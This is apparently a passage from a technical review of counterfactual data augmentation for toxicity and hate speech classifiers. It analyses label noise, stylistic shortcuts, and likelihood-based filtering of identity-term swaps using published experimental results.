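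When both errors occur together, the direction in which the cut-off moves depends on which error has the higher rate, not on which produces more wrong labels. With 150 harmless copies labelled toxic and 90 attacks labelled harmless, the labelled toxic rate is 35%, above the correct rate of 30%. But the 150 come from 840 harmless texts and the 90 from only 360 toxic ones, so $r_0$ is about 18%, $r_1$ is 25%, and the cut-off rises to 0.56. The classifier is therefore too lenient towards attacks on B, even though the data overstate how often texts about B are toxic.

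### Why a single corrected cut-off is not enough

Within group B, the learned score still rises with the true probability, so the classifier ranks the texts correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), an astronomy paper, notes that ideal classifiers for clean and noisy labels have the same ROC curve, a plot of true positives against false positives at every cut-off. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) likewise concludes that a model trained on noisy labels, with an adjusted cut-off, makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels, though the noise makes training less efficient.

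The right cut-off is the score a text with $p = 0.5$ receives, which is $(1 + r_0 - r_1)/2$. For B in the original example, it is 0.58. Natarajan and colleagues build the correction into training by giving the two kinds of mistake different weights. For texts about B, a false alarm would have a weight of 0.58 and a missed attack 0.42. On artificial data, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong.

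But a cut-off of 0.58 for all texts would let through some attacks on A, whose labels were already correct. Each group needs its own correction, which requires estimating the error rates, for example by reading a sample of the copies.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, worked out what happens when the error rates differ between groups and a developer measures fairness against the noisy labels. Suppose the classifier appears perfectly fair, flagging the same share of texts labelled toxic in both groups, $\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}$, and the same share of texts labelled harmless, $\widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}$. Their theorem gives the true difference in false positive rates:

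$$|\mathrm{FPR}_A - \mathrm{FPR}_B| = |\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}} - \widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}| \cdot |r_{0,A} - r_{0,B}|.$$

The same equation with $r_1$ gives the difference in true positive rates. In the example with 150 wrong toxic labels, suppose the classifier flags 60% of the texts labelled toxic and 10% of those labelled harmless, for both groups. For A, these are the true rates. For B, it flags 90 of the 150 mislabelled copies and 78 of the other 780 harmless texts. It therefore flags 168 of B's 930 harmless texts, or 18%, compared with 10% for A. The formula gives the same difference of 8 percentage points.

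The proof assumes that once a text's training label is fixed, its true label does not affect the classifier's decision. This assumption fits a classifier that has learned the wrong labels as thoroughly as the right ones. A classifier that had learned only the real pattern would treat the 150 copies like other harmless texts and flag 15 of them. To flag 60% of the texts labelled toxic, it would then have to flag 237 of the 270 truly toxic ones, or 88%, compared with 60% for A. The apparent equality is false in this case too, but the difference is now in the true positive rates, which would be equal under the theorem.

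Forcing the measured rates to be equal can make a classifier worse for both groups. Wang and colleagues used Adult, a census dataset common in fairness research, and flipped 30% of the women's labels, at the same rate in both directions. They then required equal true positive rates for women and men. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, although the men's labels were unchanged. The men's false positive rate rose from 47% to 84%. Errors at the same rate in both directions leave the cut-off at 0.5 in the formula, but they can still make a classifier less accurate when a developer enforces fairness on the noisy labels.

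Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. In another test on the same data, again with 30% noise in the women's labels, accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 81.4%, but the largest difference between the two groups' error rates grew from 0.5 to 7.2 percentage points.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that every harmless text about B is equally likely to have a wrong label, which isn't true of copied labels. The 150 mislabelled copies come from comments that used stereotypes about A, so they probably share words and subjects. Suppose they are all about tipping in restaurants, and that the dataset has 180 harmless texts about B and tipping. On that subject $r_0$ is 83%, and a plainly harmless text with a true probability of 0.02 scores 0.84. On every other subject $r_0$ is zero and the cut-off stays at 0.5. The classifier then flags anything about B and tipping but treats B fairly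 on other subjects, so the average cut-off of 0.40 is wrong for every subject.

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) studied such concentrated errors with artificial data, in which each example was a point on a plane in one of up to ten classes. A small neural network tolerated evenly spread errors up to a tipping point, which in theory is 50% wrong labels for two classes and 90% for ten. When the errors were concentrated on the points whose class was clearest, accuracy fell significantly at noise levels of only 10% and 20%, because such errors could create a new boundary far from the true one. The toxic label that "That's so straight" inherits from the original sentence is an error of this kind, because few readers would doubt that the altered copy is harmless.

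Later methods try to take groups into account when correcting labels. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) distinguishes errors that depend only on the true label from errors that also depend on an example's features, including its group. *GFLC* (2025) presents a method for correcting the second kind. Labels on rare texts remain hard to correct. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that corrections for noisy labels have a substantial chance of failing on rare examples, and warns that these may come from historically disadvantaged groups. With only 200 real comments about B, many ways of writing about the group will appear at most once outside the copies.

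The copies also change $p$ itself. Among the real comments about B, 10% are toxic. In the enlarged dataset the correct figure is 22.5%, so texts about B would look more dangerous than they are even if someone fixed every label. To see how much this could matter, suppose that toxic copies read just like real toxic comments about B, and harmless copies just like real harmless ones. The odds that a given text is toxic then grow by a factor of

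$$\frac{270/930}{20/180} \approx 2.6.$$

Adding the copies changes the mix of texts, so a cut-off of 0.5 in the enlarged dataset corresponds to about 0.28 among real comments. The wrong labels lower this to about 0.21. In this example the change in mix moves the boundary more than the wrong labels do, and relabelling the copies would undo only the shift from 0.28 to 0.21. The calculation probably overstates the effect, since copies of comments about A seldom read exactly like real comments about B, and a flexible model can learn to treat them differently.

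A separate cut-off for B can arise only if the classifier can treat B differently. If a program hides all group names before training, the 150 wrong labels are spread over the 1,530 harmless texts about either group, and the formula gives an error rate of about 10% and a cut-off of 0.45 for both. A simple classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word can raise the score of every comment that names B, but only a more flexible model, such as a large neural network, can also limit the increase to comments about tipping.

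### Odd phrasing as a cue

A copy can mislead a classifier even when its label is right. Swaps leave traces such as mismatched pronouns and words that few people use, and if these traces occur mostly with one label, they help to predict it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such cues, defines one as an attribute $a$ that changes the probability of a label $y$ in the training data:

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y).$$

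CDA copies both toxic and harmless comments, so odd phrasing need not be linked to either label, but it will be if swaps go wrong more often for one of them. They may well go wrong more often in toxic comments, since slang and fixed insults are hard to swap. Suppose every label in the example is right, but 200 of the 400 toxic copies are oddly phrased, compared with 60 of the 600 harmless copies and none of the real comments. Then 77% of the oddly phrased texts about B are toxic, compared with 23% of the rest. A classifier that learns this pattern may flag harmless comments about B by people who write unusual English, such as learners, and give fluent attacks lower toxicity scores. Both error rates in the formula are zero here, so checking the labels would find no errors.

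Models do learn from style in this way. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite short texts in formal or casual English, making texts with more excited emotions more likely to be formal. They trained classifiers on the rewritten texts, then tested them with the pattern intact and with it reversed. BERT's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.31 when the pattern was reversed, and that of the much larger Llama 3 fell from 0.74 to 0.42. The drop was generally smaller when the link between style and label was weaker. Occasional odd copies should therefore matter less than a systematic difference, though *UNMASK* points out that a trained model may rely on only some of the cues in its data, so the damage is hard to predict from the data alone.

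Sentences made by rule can be very easy to recognise. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model must choose the right caption for a picture. Programs had made the wrong captions by replacing or rearranging words, producing sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse". On nine of ten tasks, a program that scored only the plausibility or grammar of the captions, without the picture, outperformed the best image models. The odd caption was always the wrong one in those tests, so the cue was far stronger than it would be in most augmented training sets. Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more natural captions, then balanced the dataset so that the right caption was no more likely than the wrong one to have the higher plausibility or grammar score.

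### Guessing the likeliest context

A classifier can still treat groups differently even when every copy is fluent. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) analyses a "context-guessing machine", which is any person or program that picks the most likely reading of a text and then writes a counterfactual for that reading only.

Their example is a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine reviewers in ten are straightforward and one is sarcastic:

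| Reviewer | Liked the product | Disliked the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

If equal numbers of reviewers like and dislike the product, 90% of reviews with a positive tone come from people who liked it. A context-guessing machine therefore treats the reviewer as satisfied and straightforward, and its counterfactual is the same review in a negative tone. But the reviewer might have been sarcastic and disappointed, in which case they would have written in a neutral tone if they had liked the product. Because the machine never produces this neutral version, the classifier learns to give the positive and negative versions the same score, but training doesn't constrain its score for the neutral one.

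In general terms, let $x$ be the text and $z$ the feature that should not matter, here the reviewer's opinion. A complete set of counterfactuals covers every value of $z$ that could have produced $x$. The machine keeps only the most probable value,

$$z^{\mathrm{MAP}}(x) = \arg\max_z P(Z = z \mid X = x).$$

The texts it generates are a subset of the complete set, so training on them never requires more consistency than training on the complete set, and sometimes requires less. Mouli and colleagues prove this with a small mathematical model in which a classifier trained on the complete set must ignore a feature entirely, while one trained on the generated set need not. The proof shows that gaps can occur, but it does not estimate how often, or how badly a real classifier would handle the missing versions.

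The same thing could happen with identity terms. Some writers use "queer" to describe themselves, while others use it as a slur. A program that always assumes the more common use will write counterfactuals only for that use. Mouli and colleagues recommend sampling the context from $P(Z \mid X)$, or covering all the likely contexts, and giving human writers suggestions for the same purpose. Preferring the most plausible copy would work against this, because it would tend to favour the most common reading.

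### When a nonsensical copy does little harm

Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, argue that some nonsensical copies do less damage than earlier analysis implied. They use label-flipping counterfactuals in a task where a classifier rates a beer's smell from a review such as "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." Beers that smell good usually taste good, so the classifier may learn to judge smell from the sentence about taste.

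To break this link, the program picks the sentence that it thinks determines the rating, replaces it with one of the opposite opinion, and flips the label. Sometimes it picks the taste sentence by mistake. Earlier work assumed the worst case, in which the program then reverses the opinion about taste:

- **Worst case:** "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible."
- **Nonsensical case:** "This beer smells great. It smells terrible."

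Both copies have a negative label for smell. The worst-case copy trains the classifier to predict the smell label from taste, because the label matches the description of the taste and contradicts the description of the smell. The nonsensical copy contradicts itself, but it has no sentence about taste, and "It smells terrible" fits the new label.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of reviews in which the program picks the wrong sentence. In the enlarged dataset, the link between the smell sentence and the label becomes

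$$w\,P(\text{label} \mid \text{smell}) + (1 - w)\,P(\text{label}),$$

where $w = 1$ would preserve the link completely and $w = 0$ would destroy it. If every mistake is a worst-case one, $w = 1 - \alpha$. If the program always inserts a sentence about smell, even in the wrong place, $w = 1 - \alpha/2$. With mistakes in 30% of reviews, $w$ is 0.70 in the worst case and 0.85 with nonsensical copies. The unwanted link with taste keeps 30% of its strength in the worst case and 15% with nonsensical copies.

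Plyler and Chi use this result to justify repeating the process. A classifier trained on the first batch of copies chooses sentences better and so makes a better second batch. They measured how often human annotators had also marked the classifier's chosen sentence as relevant. For the smell of beer, this rate rose from 56% without augmentation to 78% after one round and 94% after the last. For the cleanliness of hotels, it stayed between 54% and 56%.

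The calculation makes the strong assumptions that a review has only two aspects, that each is either good or bad with equal probability, and that the inserted sentence always matches the flipped label. The proof that repetition helps also requires the first round's error rate to be below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, each round makes the choice of sentences worse.

An identity swap meets few of these conditions. It keeps the old label and inserts a group name, which gives no reason for that label. "Give me a gay answer", labeled harmless, contains no evidence comparable to "It smells terrible". But the analysis shows that an absurd sentence can still contain useful evidence for its label, so a filter that selects copies only by how natural they sound may discard some that would have helped.

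## What toxicity and hate speech classifiers learned from counterfactuals

Training on counterfactuals can make a classifier worse because some labels are wrong, some sentences are implausible, or the classifier learns to rely too heavily on a few words. Experiments on toxicity and hate speech include clear cases of wrong labels and over-reliance. The evidence on implausible text is much weaker, mostly because researchers seldom varied plausibility separately from other factors.

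### Swapped identity terms

Garg and colleagues compared CDA with other remedies on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Their classifiers were small convolutional neural networks, which scan a text a few words at a time. They took 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues, used 35 for swaps during training, and held out 12 to test whether any improvement carried over to new words. They used the other three, which were two-word phrases, only in testing. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

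To measure fairness, they used short comments from another forum, where identity terms were more common, and sentences built from templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE". Besides CDA and logit pairing, they tried "blindness", which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The table shows the CTF gap for the 35 training terms. In the table, λ is the strength of the logit-pairing penalty.

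| Method | Real harmless comments | Real toxic comments | Harmless templates | Toxic templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.061 |
| CDA | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Logit pairing on harmless comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

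Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) barely reduced the gap in toxicity scores between real harmless comments and their counterfactuals, and it widened the gap on harmless templates. For one pair of sentences, the gap narrowed but stayed large. "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.82, while "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.11. Logit pairing probably worked much better because it penalises this gap directly.

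The increase on harmless templates is harder to explain. Asymmetric pairs in the test can't be the cause, because every template sentence should get the same label whichever group it names. Wrong labels copied from toxic comments might have caused it during training, as might nonsensical swaps in the training data. A model trained on copies of harmless comments alone would have helped to distinguish these two causes, but Garg and colleagues did not report one.

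None of this showed up in overall performance. For every method, the chance that a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one was between 96.2% and 96.4%.

### The attacks that logit pairing missed

Among test comments with identity terms, equalizing scores with λ = 5 caused the model to miss 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected model had caught. One author judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. In another 20 cases, only the λ = 5 model was right, and none of those had asymmetric counterfactuals.

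So the false assumption that the label stays the same accounts for about a third of the new misses. The other 56 comments would presumably be just as toxic about another group. The most likely explanation for these misses is that the uncorrected model had treated the identity term itself as evidence of toxicity, which was unfair to harmless comments but helped catch attacks. Once the penalty removed that evidence, borderline attacks fell below the cut-off. This would happen even if every counterfactual were fluent and every label correct.

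The misses were spread unevenly across groups. The average difference in true positive rates between identity terms grew from 0.082 to 0.112, while the difference in true negative rates (the share of harmless comments let through) fell from 0.084 to 0.041. During training, the program replaced each identity term in a comment with another at random, so it must have produced many odd sentences, but the error analysis did not cover them.

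### Why sparing the toxic comments did not work

Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among harmless comments, so they also tried applying the penalty to harmless comments alone. This was meant to let the model still score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, but its CTF gap on toxic comments was only 0.029, compared with 0.241 for the uncorrected model.

The reason lies in how the network stores words. It represents each word by one list of numbers, its embedding, and uses the same embedding in harmless and toxic comments alike. The easiest way to give "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" equal scores is to make the two embeddings nearly the same, and after that the network can hardly tell the words apart anywhere. Garg and colleagues measured the similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

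$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average for pairs of identity terms was 0.25 in the uncorrected model. With λ = 5 it rose to 0.87 when the penalty covered all comments and to 0.81 when it covered only harmless ones.

This may not be the whole explanation. The distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ of length 1 is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(u, v)}$, so a rise in cosine similarity from 0.25 to 0.81 only halves the distance, from about 1.22 to 0.62. The gap on toxic comments fell by a factor of eight, even though the penalty was weaker. Later layers probably learned to ignore much of the remaining difference.

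This result is a problem for methods that protect asymmetric pairs by leaving them out of the penalty, because the remaining pairs can still merge the words. A larger model that reads each word in context could more easily distinguish the two uses, but these experiments did not include one. Merging also does little for words outside the list. For the 12 held-out terms, the gap on harmless comments was 0.091 without correction, 0.076 with the strongest penalty and 0.095 when the penalty covered only harmless comments.

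### A Dutch test with a larger model

Bauer and colleagues repeated part of this work in 2025 with BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT. They trained it further on four sets of counterfactuals and tested it on 34 short templates, half harmless ("hug [identity term]") and half toxic ("destroy [identity term]"). The gap on harmless templates fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less. On toxic templates it rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32, depending on the set. For religion it rose from 0.02 to at least 0.20, though for skin colour it fell.

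The researchers' own comparison gives little support to their suspicion that unrealistic counterfactuals were to blame. Language models wrote the most natural sentences, and training on those raised the toxic gap to 0.26 and 0.32. The smallest increase, to 0.20, came from swaps chosen by sentence likelihood, which included ungrammatical sentences and phrases like "coming out as young". That set was also by far the largest, so its size may have made up for its lower quality.

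There is a simpler possible explanation. Their version of the gap compares predicted labels, not scores. If a classifier flags a share $s$ of the versions of a template, two versions picked at random get different labels with probability

$$2s(1 - s).$$

If the share flagged falls from 95% to 85%, this rises from about 0.10 to 0.26. The retrained Dutch classifiers were more lenient, catching about 80% of offensive posts in the ordinary test data, compared with 91% for the uncorrected one. A general drop in flagging could therefore widen the gap on toxic templates even if the counterfactuals contained no noise. Separating this effect from that of noise would require training sets of equal size and a report of how often each classifier flagged the toxic templates.

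### Correct edits that cause false alarms

In 2022, Sen and colleagues tested label-flipping counterfactuals as training data for sexism and hate speech classifiers. Crowdworkers had rewritten sexist tweets to make them harmless, and trained annotators had edited hateful texts to make them harmless and harmless texts to make them hateful. The edited texts made up half of the hate speech training set and a quarter of the sexism training set, where they replaced half of the harmless tweets.

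The researchers trained BERT and logistic regression, a simpler classifier that adds up a weight for each word. They tested both classifiers on posts from other sources that contained gendered words or identity terms, and on HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences, many of which use identity terms harmlessly. In the table, "missed" is the share of sexist or hateful texts the classifier did not flag. Each cell gives the figure without edits, then with them.

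| Task and classifier | Test | False positive rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | Other sources | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, logistic regression | Other sources | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
| Hate speech, BERT | Other sources | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | Other sources | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
| Sexism, BERT | HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
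| Sexism, logistic regression | HateCheck | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |
| Hate speech, BERT | HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | HateCheck | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |

The classifiers caught more abuse in all eight comparisons, but in seven they also wrongly flagged more harmless text. The exception was BERT on HateCheck's hate speech test, where it learned from the edits to recognise sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. This may be because more than half of the hate speech edits changed words that express feelings.

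Over-reliance on identity terms fits better than wrong labels or nonsense, which are unlikely to be the main cause because people wrote these edits specifically to change the label. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sexist tweets and 300 of 1,000 harmless ones contain a gendered word. About 73% of the tweets with such a word are then sexist. If 500 edited tweets without gendered words replace half of the harmless tweets, the figure rises to 84%, and the word becomes a stronger sign of sexism.

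To test this, Sen and colleagues compared edits that changed identity terms or gendered words with edits that changed something else, for instance by adding "not". On HateCheck, training on the identity and gender edits produced the highest false positive rates for both hate speech and sexism. On posts from other sources, this was clear only for hate speech. On test posts from the training source, the difference also varied by task. For hate speech, BERT's false positive rate was 8% with identity and gender edits and 0% with the other edits, but there were only 40 harmless posts, so 8% is about three of them. For sexism, the rates were 29% and 27%, and a mixture of both kinds gave 25%.

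The design leaves two other explanations open. In the sexism data, the edits replaced ordinary harmless tweets, so the classifier saw fewer normal uses of gendered words, regardless of what it learned from the edits. A classifier that had become more likely to flag any text would also produce more false positives and fewer false negatives. Comparing false positive rates at the same false negative rate would have tested the second explanation.

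### How an edit to one word hides the others

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show how a correct edit can mislead a classifier. For example, the sexist sentence "I hate women" might be edited to the harmless "I hate Mondays". Because "hate" occurs in both sentences, it doesn't help tell them apart, and a classifier can learn from the pair to rely on "women" alone. But it needs both words, since "I admire women" is also harmless.

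Their mathematical version uses a linear model and a label $y$ that is either 1 or −1. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both genuine evidence, with averages $y\mu_1$ and $y\mu_2$. An editor flips the label by reversing $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ alone. Consider $x_2$ among all examples now labelled 1:

- In the originals, its average is $\mu_2$.
- In the edited copies, which come from originals labelled −1, its average is $-\mu_2$.
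- With equal numbers of both, the overall average is 0.

The same happens for the label −1, so $x_2$ no longer predicts the label and the model gives it no weight. Edits are supposed to remove misleading features this way, but they also remove useful features that the editor left unchanged. Joshi and He prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained on such edits does worse than one trained on the originals alone if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total useful signal, measured by $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$.

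One test of the idea used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained only on edits that inserted words scored 55% on edits that added or removed negation, compared with 69% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Accuracy on new data improved when the training set covered more types of edit.

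The edits also strengthened a known shortcut. Sentences containing "not" or "no" are disproportionately contradictions in ordinary data for this task, and even more so in the edited data. On negated sentences that were not contradictions, accuracy was 63% after ordinary training and 56% after training on edits, though both figures varied by about four points between runs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) similarly reports that human edits gave no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data.

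These results don't depend on wrong labels or odd sentences. But they concern negation, not social groups, so they support the explanation for Sen and colleagues' false alarms without proving it.

### Automatic edits that leave the label unchanged

Human edits are expensive, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, generated edits with three language models: Polyjuice (based on GPT-2), Flan-T5 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The researchers assumed that every edit had changed the label, as a fully automatic system would. Two of them then labelled 100 edits from each model for each task without seeing the originals.

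Of the sexism edits, 57% had the wrong label, as did 70% of the hate speech edits. ChatGPT had the lowest error rates, at 14% and 42%, so the other two methods averaged about 79% and 84%. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", and the new sentence went into the training set labeled as non-sexist.

ChatGPT sometimes refused when asked for a hateful version of a harmless text. The researchers' filter removed refusals containing the phrase "As a language model" but missed others, so the training data included appeals for respect and kindness labelled "hate".

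To see which edits were hard to learn, they calculated how much each text helped a classifier predict its label:

$$\log_2 P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) - \log_2 P(\text{label}).$$

If both labels are equally common, the score is 1 when the classifier gives the assigned label a probability of 100%, and negative when it gives that label less than 50%. One refusal scored −4.4, which means the classifier gave "hate" a probability of about 2%. Four of the five hardest hate speech edits were refusals.

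However, a high score does not prove that a label is right. All five of the easiest hate speech edits contained the word "filthy", and one described the coronavirus as a filthy disease. That sentence attacks no group, but the classifier associated the word with hate so strongly that it predicted the wrong label. Both the labelling error and the classifier's over-reliance on "filthy" came from ChatGPT's tendency to add that word to make text hateful.

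Classifiers trained on human edits did best on hate speech from new sources, followed by those trained on ChatGPT's edits, with those trained on the other two models' edits well behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits did best. Wrong labels are the most obvious explanation for the ranking. All the sexism edits were labelled "harmless", so the wrongly labelled ones were those that were still sexist. If 79% of the edits were wrong and every other label right, 28% of the truly sexist texts in the training set would have the wrong label. If such errors were spread evenly, they would raise the effective cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.70, according to the noise formula. With ChatGPT's error rate of 14%, the cut-off would rise only to about 0.53.

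But the sets also differed in how many words were changed. ChatGPT changed about 12 words per sexism edit, human editors and Flan-T5 between two and three, and Polyjuice fewer than two. The researchers did not retrain a classifier on the same edits with corrected labels, which would have shown how much of the damage came from incorrect labels. Their main results are F1 scores, which do not distinguish false alarms from missed abuse.

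Newer models change labels more reliably. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt had label flip scores between 49% and 59% across three datasets, and GPT-4o scored between 79% and almost 100%. *iFlip* changed labels much more often than other methods by giving a model repeated feedback on its edits, so a single attempt still often fails. These rates also depend on who judges the edits. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), human annotators judged that every edit in one dataset changed the label, while language models accepted fewer.

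### What has changed with newer classifiers

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returned to the sexism tweets with RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, and edits by GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary training gave 49% accuracy on human-edited tweets, and its method gave 88%. On statements from a different source, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.4%, about the same as with human edits. The method also trains the classifier to place originals and edits far apart in its internal representation, so the edits alone may not explain the gains. The accuracy figures also don't separate false alarms about women from missed sexism, so they cannot show whether the problem from 2022 remains.

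Many current classifiers are general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction and have not been trained on counterfactuals for the task. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them on 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in with seven groups. All four had a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts, above 95%. But two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. For example, Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The first judgement may be defensible, but it should then apply to both sentences.

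HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding the definition to the instruction did not close the gap. Hy4's excess for women was still 6.7 points, and its excess for immigrants, whom the definition does not mention, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

Most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when the wording was the same for every group. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use for themselves. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. On templates that were identical for every group, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points.

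## Filtering by sentence likelihood

If implausible swaps harm a classifier, a program could score each swap for plausibility and drop the least plausible before training. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues built such a filter for hate speech in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) and developed it further in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021). They measured plausibility by the probability a language model assigns to the whole sentence. A stereotype about one group should become less likely when the sentence names another group, so a drop in likelihood should indicate an asymmetric counterfactual.

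### How the filter chooses

The filter handles each post that mentions a group as follows:

1. A program replaces the identity term with other terms from a list of 77. The list combines Dixon and colleagues' terms with related words from WordNet, a dictionary database.
2. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, computes the log-likelihood of every version: $\log P(x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$.
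3. The program keeps a counterfactual $x'$ only if $P(x') \geq P(x)$, meaning that it is at least as likely as the original.
4. During training, logit pairing penalises any difference between the classifier's raw score for the post and its scores for the remaining counterfactuals.

In a made-up example, the post is "All Mexicans should go back to their own country". The total log-probability of each version is the log-probability of the group word plus that of all the other words.

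| Group named | Group word | Other words | Whole sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexicans (original) | −10.5 | −27.5 | −38.0 | |
| Immigrants | −9.5 | −26.0 | −35.5 | Kept |
| Arabs | −11.6 | −27.3 | −38.9 | Discarded |
| Women | −7.7 | −33.5 | −41.2 | Discarded |

The version about immigrants is about 12 times ($e^{2.5}$) as likely as the original. The version about Arabs is 41% as likely, and the one about women 4%. If the classifier's logits are 2.0 for Mexicans and 1.2 for immigrants, the pair adds 0.8λ to the training loss, or 0.16 at the λ of 0.2 that the team used in 2021. The other two versions add nothing, so the loss doesn't penalize the classifier for scoring them differently from the original.

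The rule works in only one direction. If the original post is about women, the other three versions are all more likely than the original, so they all pass, and the penalty still pulls the scores for women and Mexicans together.

This is a weakness when a swap turns a harmless sentence into an attack, as when "Jews" replaces "Christians" in "Christians own most of the banks here". The antisemitic accusation is common, so the new sentence may well be more likely than the original and pass the filter. The filter is therefore better at removing group-specific insults that no longer work after a swap than at removing insults that a swap creates. In the noise formula, it can lower $r_0$, the share of harmless texts labelled toxic, but it does little to lower $r_1$, the share of toxic texts labelled harmless.

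### What the scores picked out on Gab

The team first tried the scores on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They selected the roughly 2 million posts, out of 15 million, that mentioned exactly one term on the list, and ranked each original among its 64 counterfactuals.

The original ranked first in 2.9% of posts and in the top tenth in 13.9%. A random order would put it first one time in 65, or 1.5%, and in the top tenth about 10% of the time. The scores were only slightly better than chance at picking the word the writer had used, probably because common words get a high likelihood in almost any sentence. Typical ranks also varied widely from term to term, with a standard deviation of about 15 places. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took this as a sign that some groups attract more stereotyped language, but differences in word frequency would produce the same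 pattern.

The scores do seem to depend on meaning. When the original term ranked second, the top-ranked term belonged to the same social category, such as race or gender, in 86% of cases.

Three annotators then took two tests. In the first, they saw 500 posts whose original term had ranked first, with that term removed, and tried to pick it from four options. They were right 74.88% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so these posts usually contain clues to the group. But the posts came from the 2.9% where the model's ranking was clearest, and the team did not run the same test on other posts.

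The second test is closer to what the filter does. Annotators saw 250 sentences with two possible swaps each and chose the swap that better preserved the sentence's hatefulness and likelihood. They agreed with GPT-2 63.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that is about 0.26, compared with 0.71 among the annotators themselves. The annotators evidently shared a view of which swaps were suitable, and GPT-2's likelihoods only partly matched it.

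All three annotators co-wrote the paper. They had not seen the sentences before, and the team argued that experts with a shared definition of hate speech would judge more consistently than novices. But the annotators knew what the method was meant to find, so independent annotators might have agreed with it less.

### Results for hate speech classifiers

In 2021 the team trained BERT on the Gab Hate Corpus, where 2,254 of 27,557 posts are hateful, and on a set of posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, where 1,196 of 10,944 are hateful. They compared the filter with other ways of choosing swaps for logit pairing. One, following Garg and colleagues, used every swap of non-hateful posts.

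The table also gives two measures of how unevenly each classifier treated the groups. Both are standard deviations across identity terms, so lower is better. The false positive rates come from *New York Times* text, which the team assumed to be free of hate speech.

| Method | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Spread of true positive rates, Gab / Stormfront | Spread of false positive rates, Gab / Stormfront |
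|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 73.30 | 78.52 | 38.3 / 40.8 | 6.6 / 11.5 |
| Identity terms hidden | 71.24 | 70.91 | 39.0 / 43.4 | 2.5 / 8.3 |
| All swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.02 | 77.62 | 39.6 / 42.5 | 7.7 / 5.0 |
| Swaps within a category | 62.10 | 80.31 | 38.4 / 41.8 | 0.2 / 9.8 |
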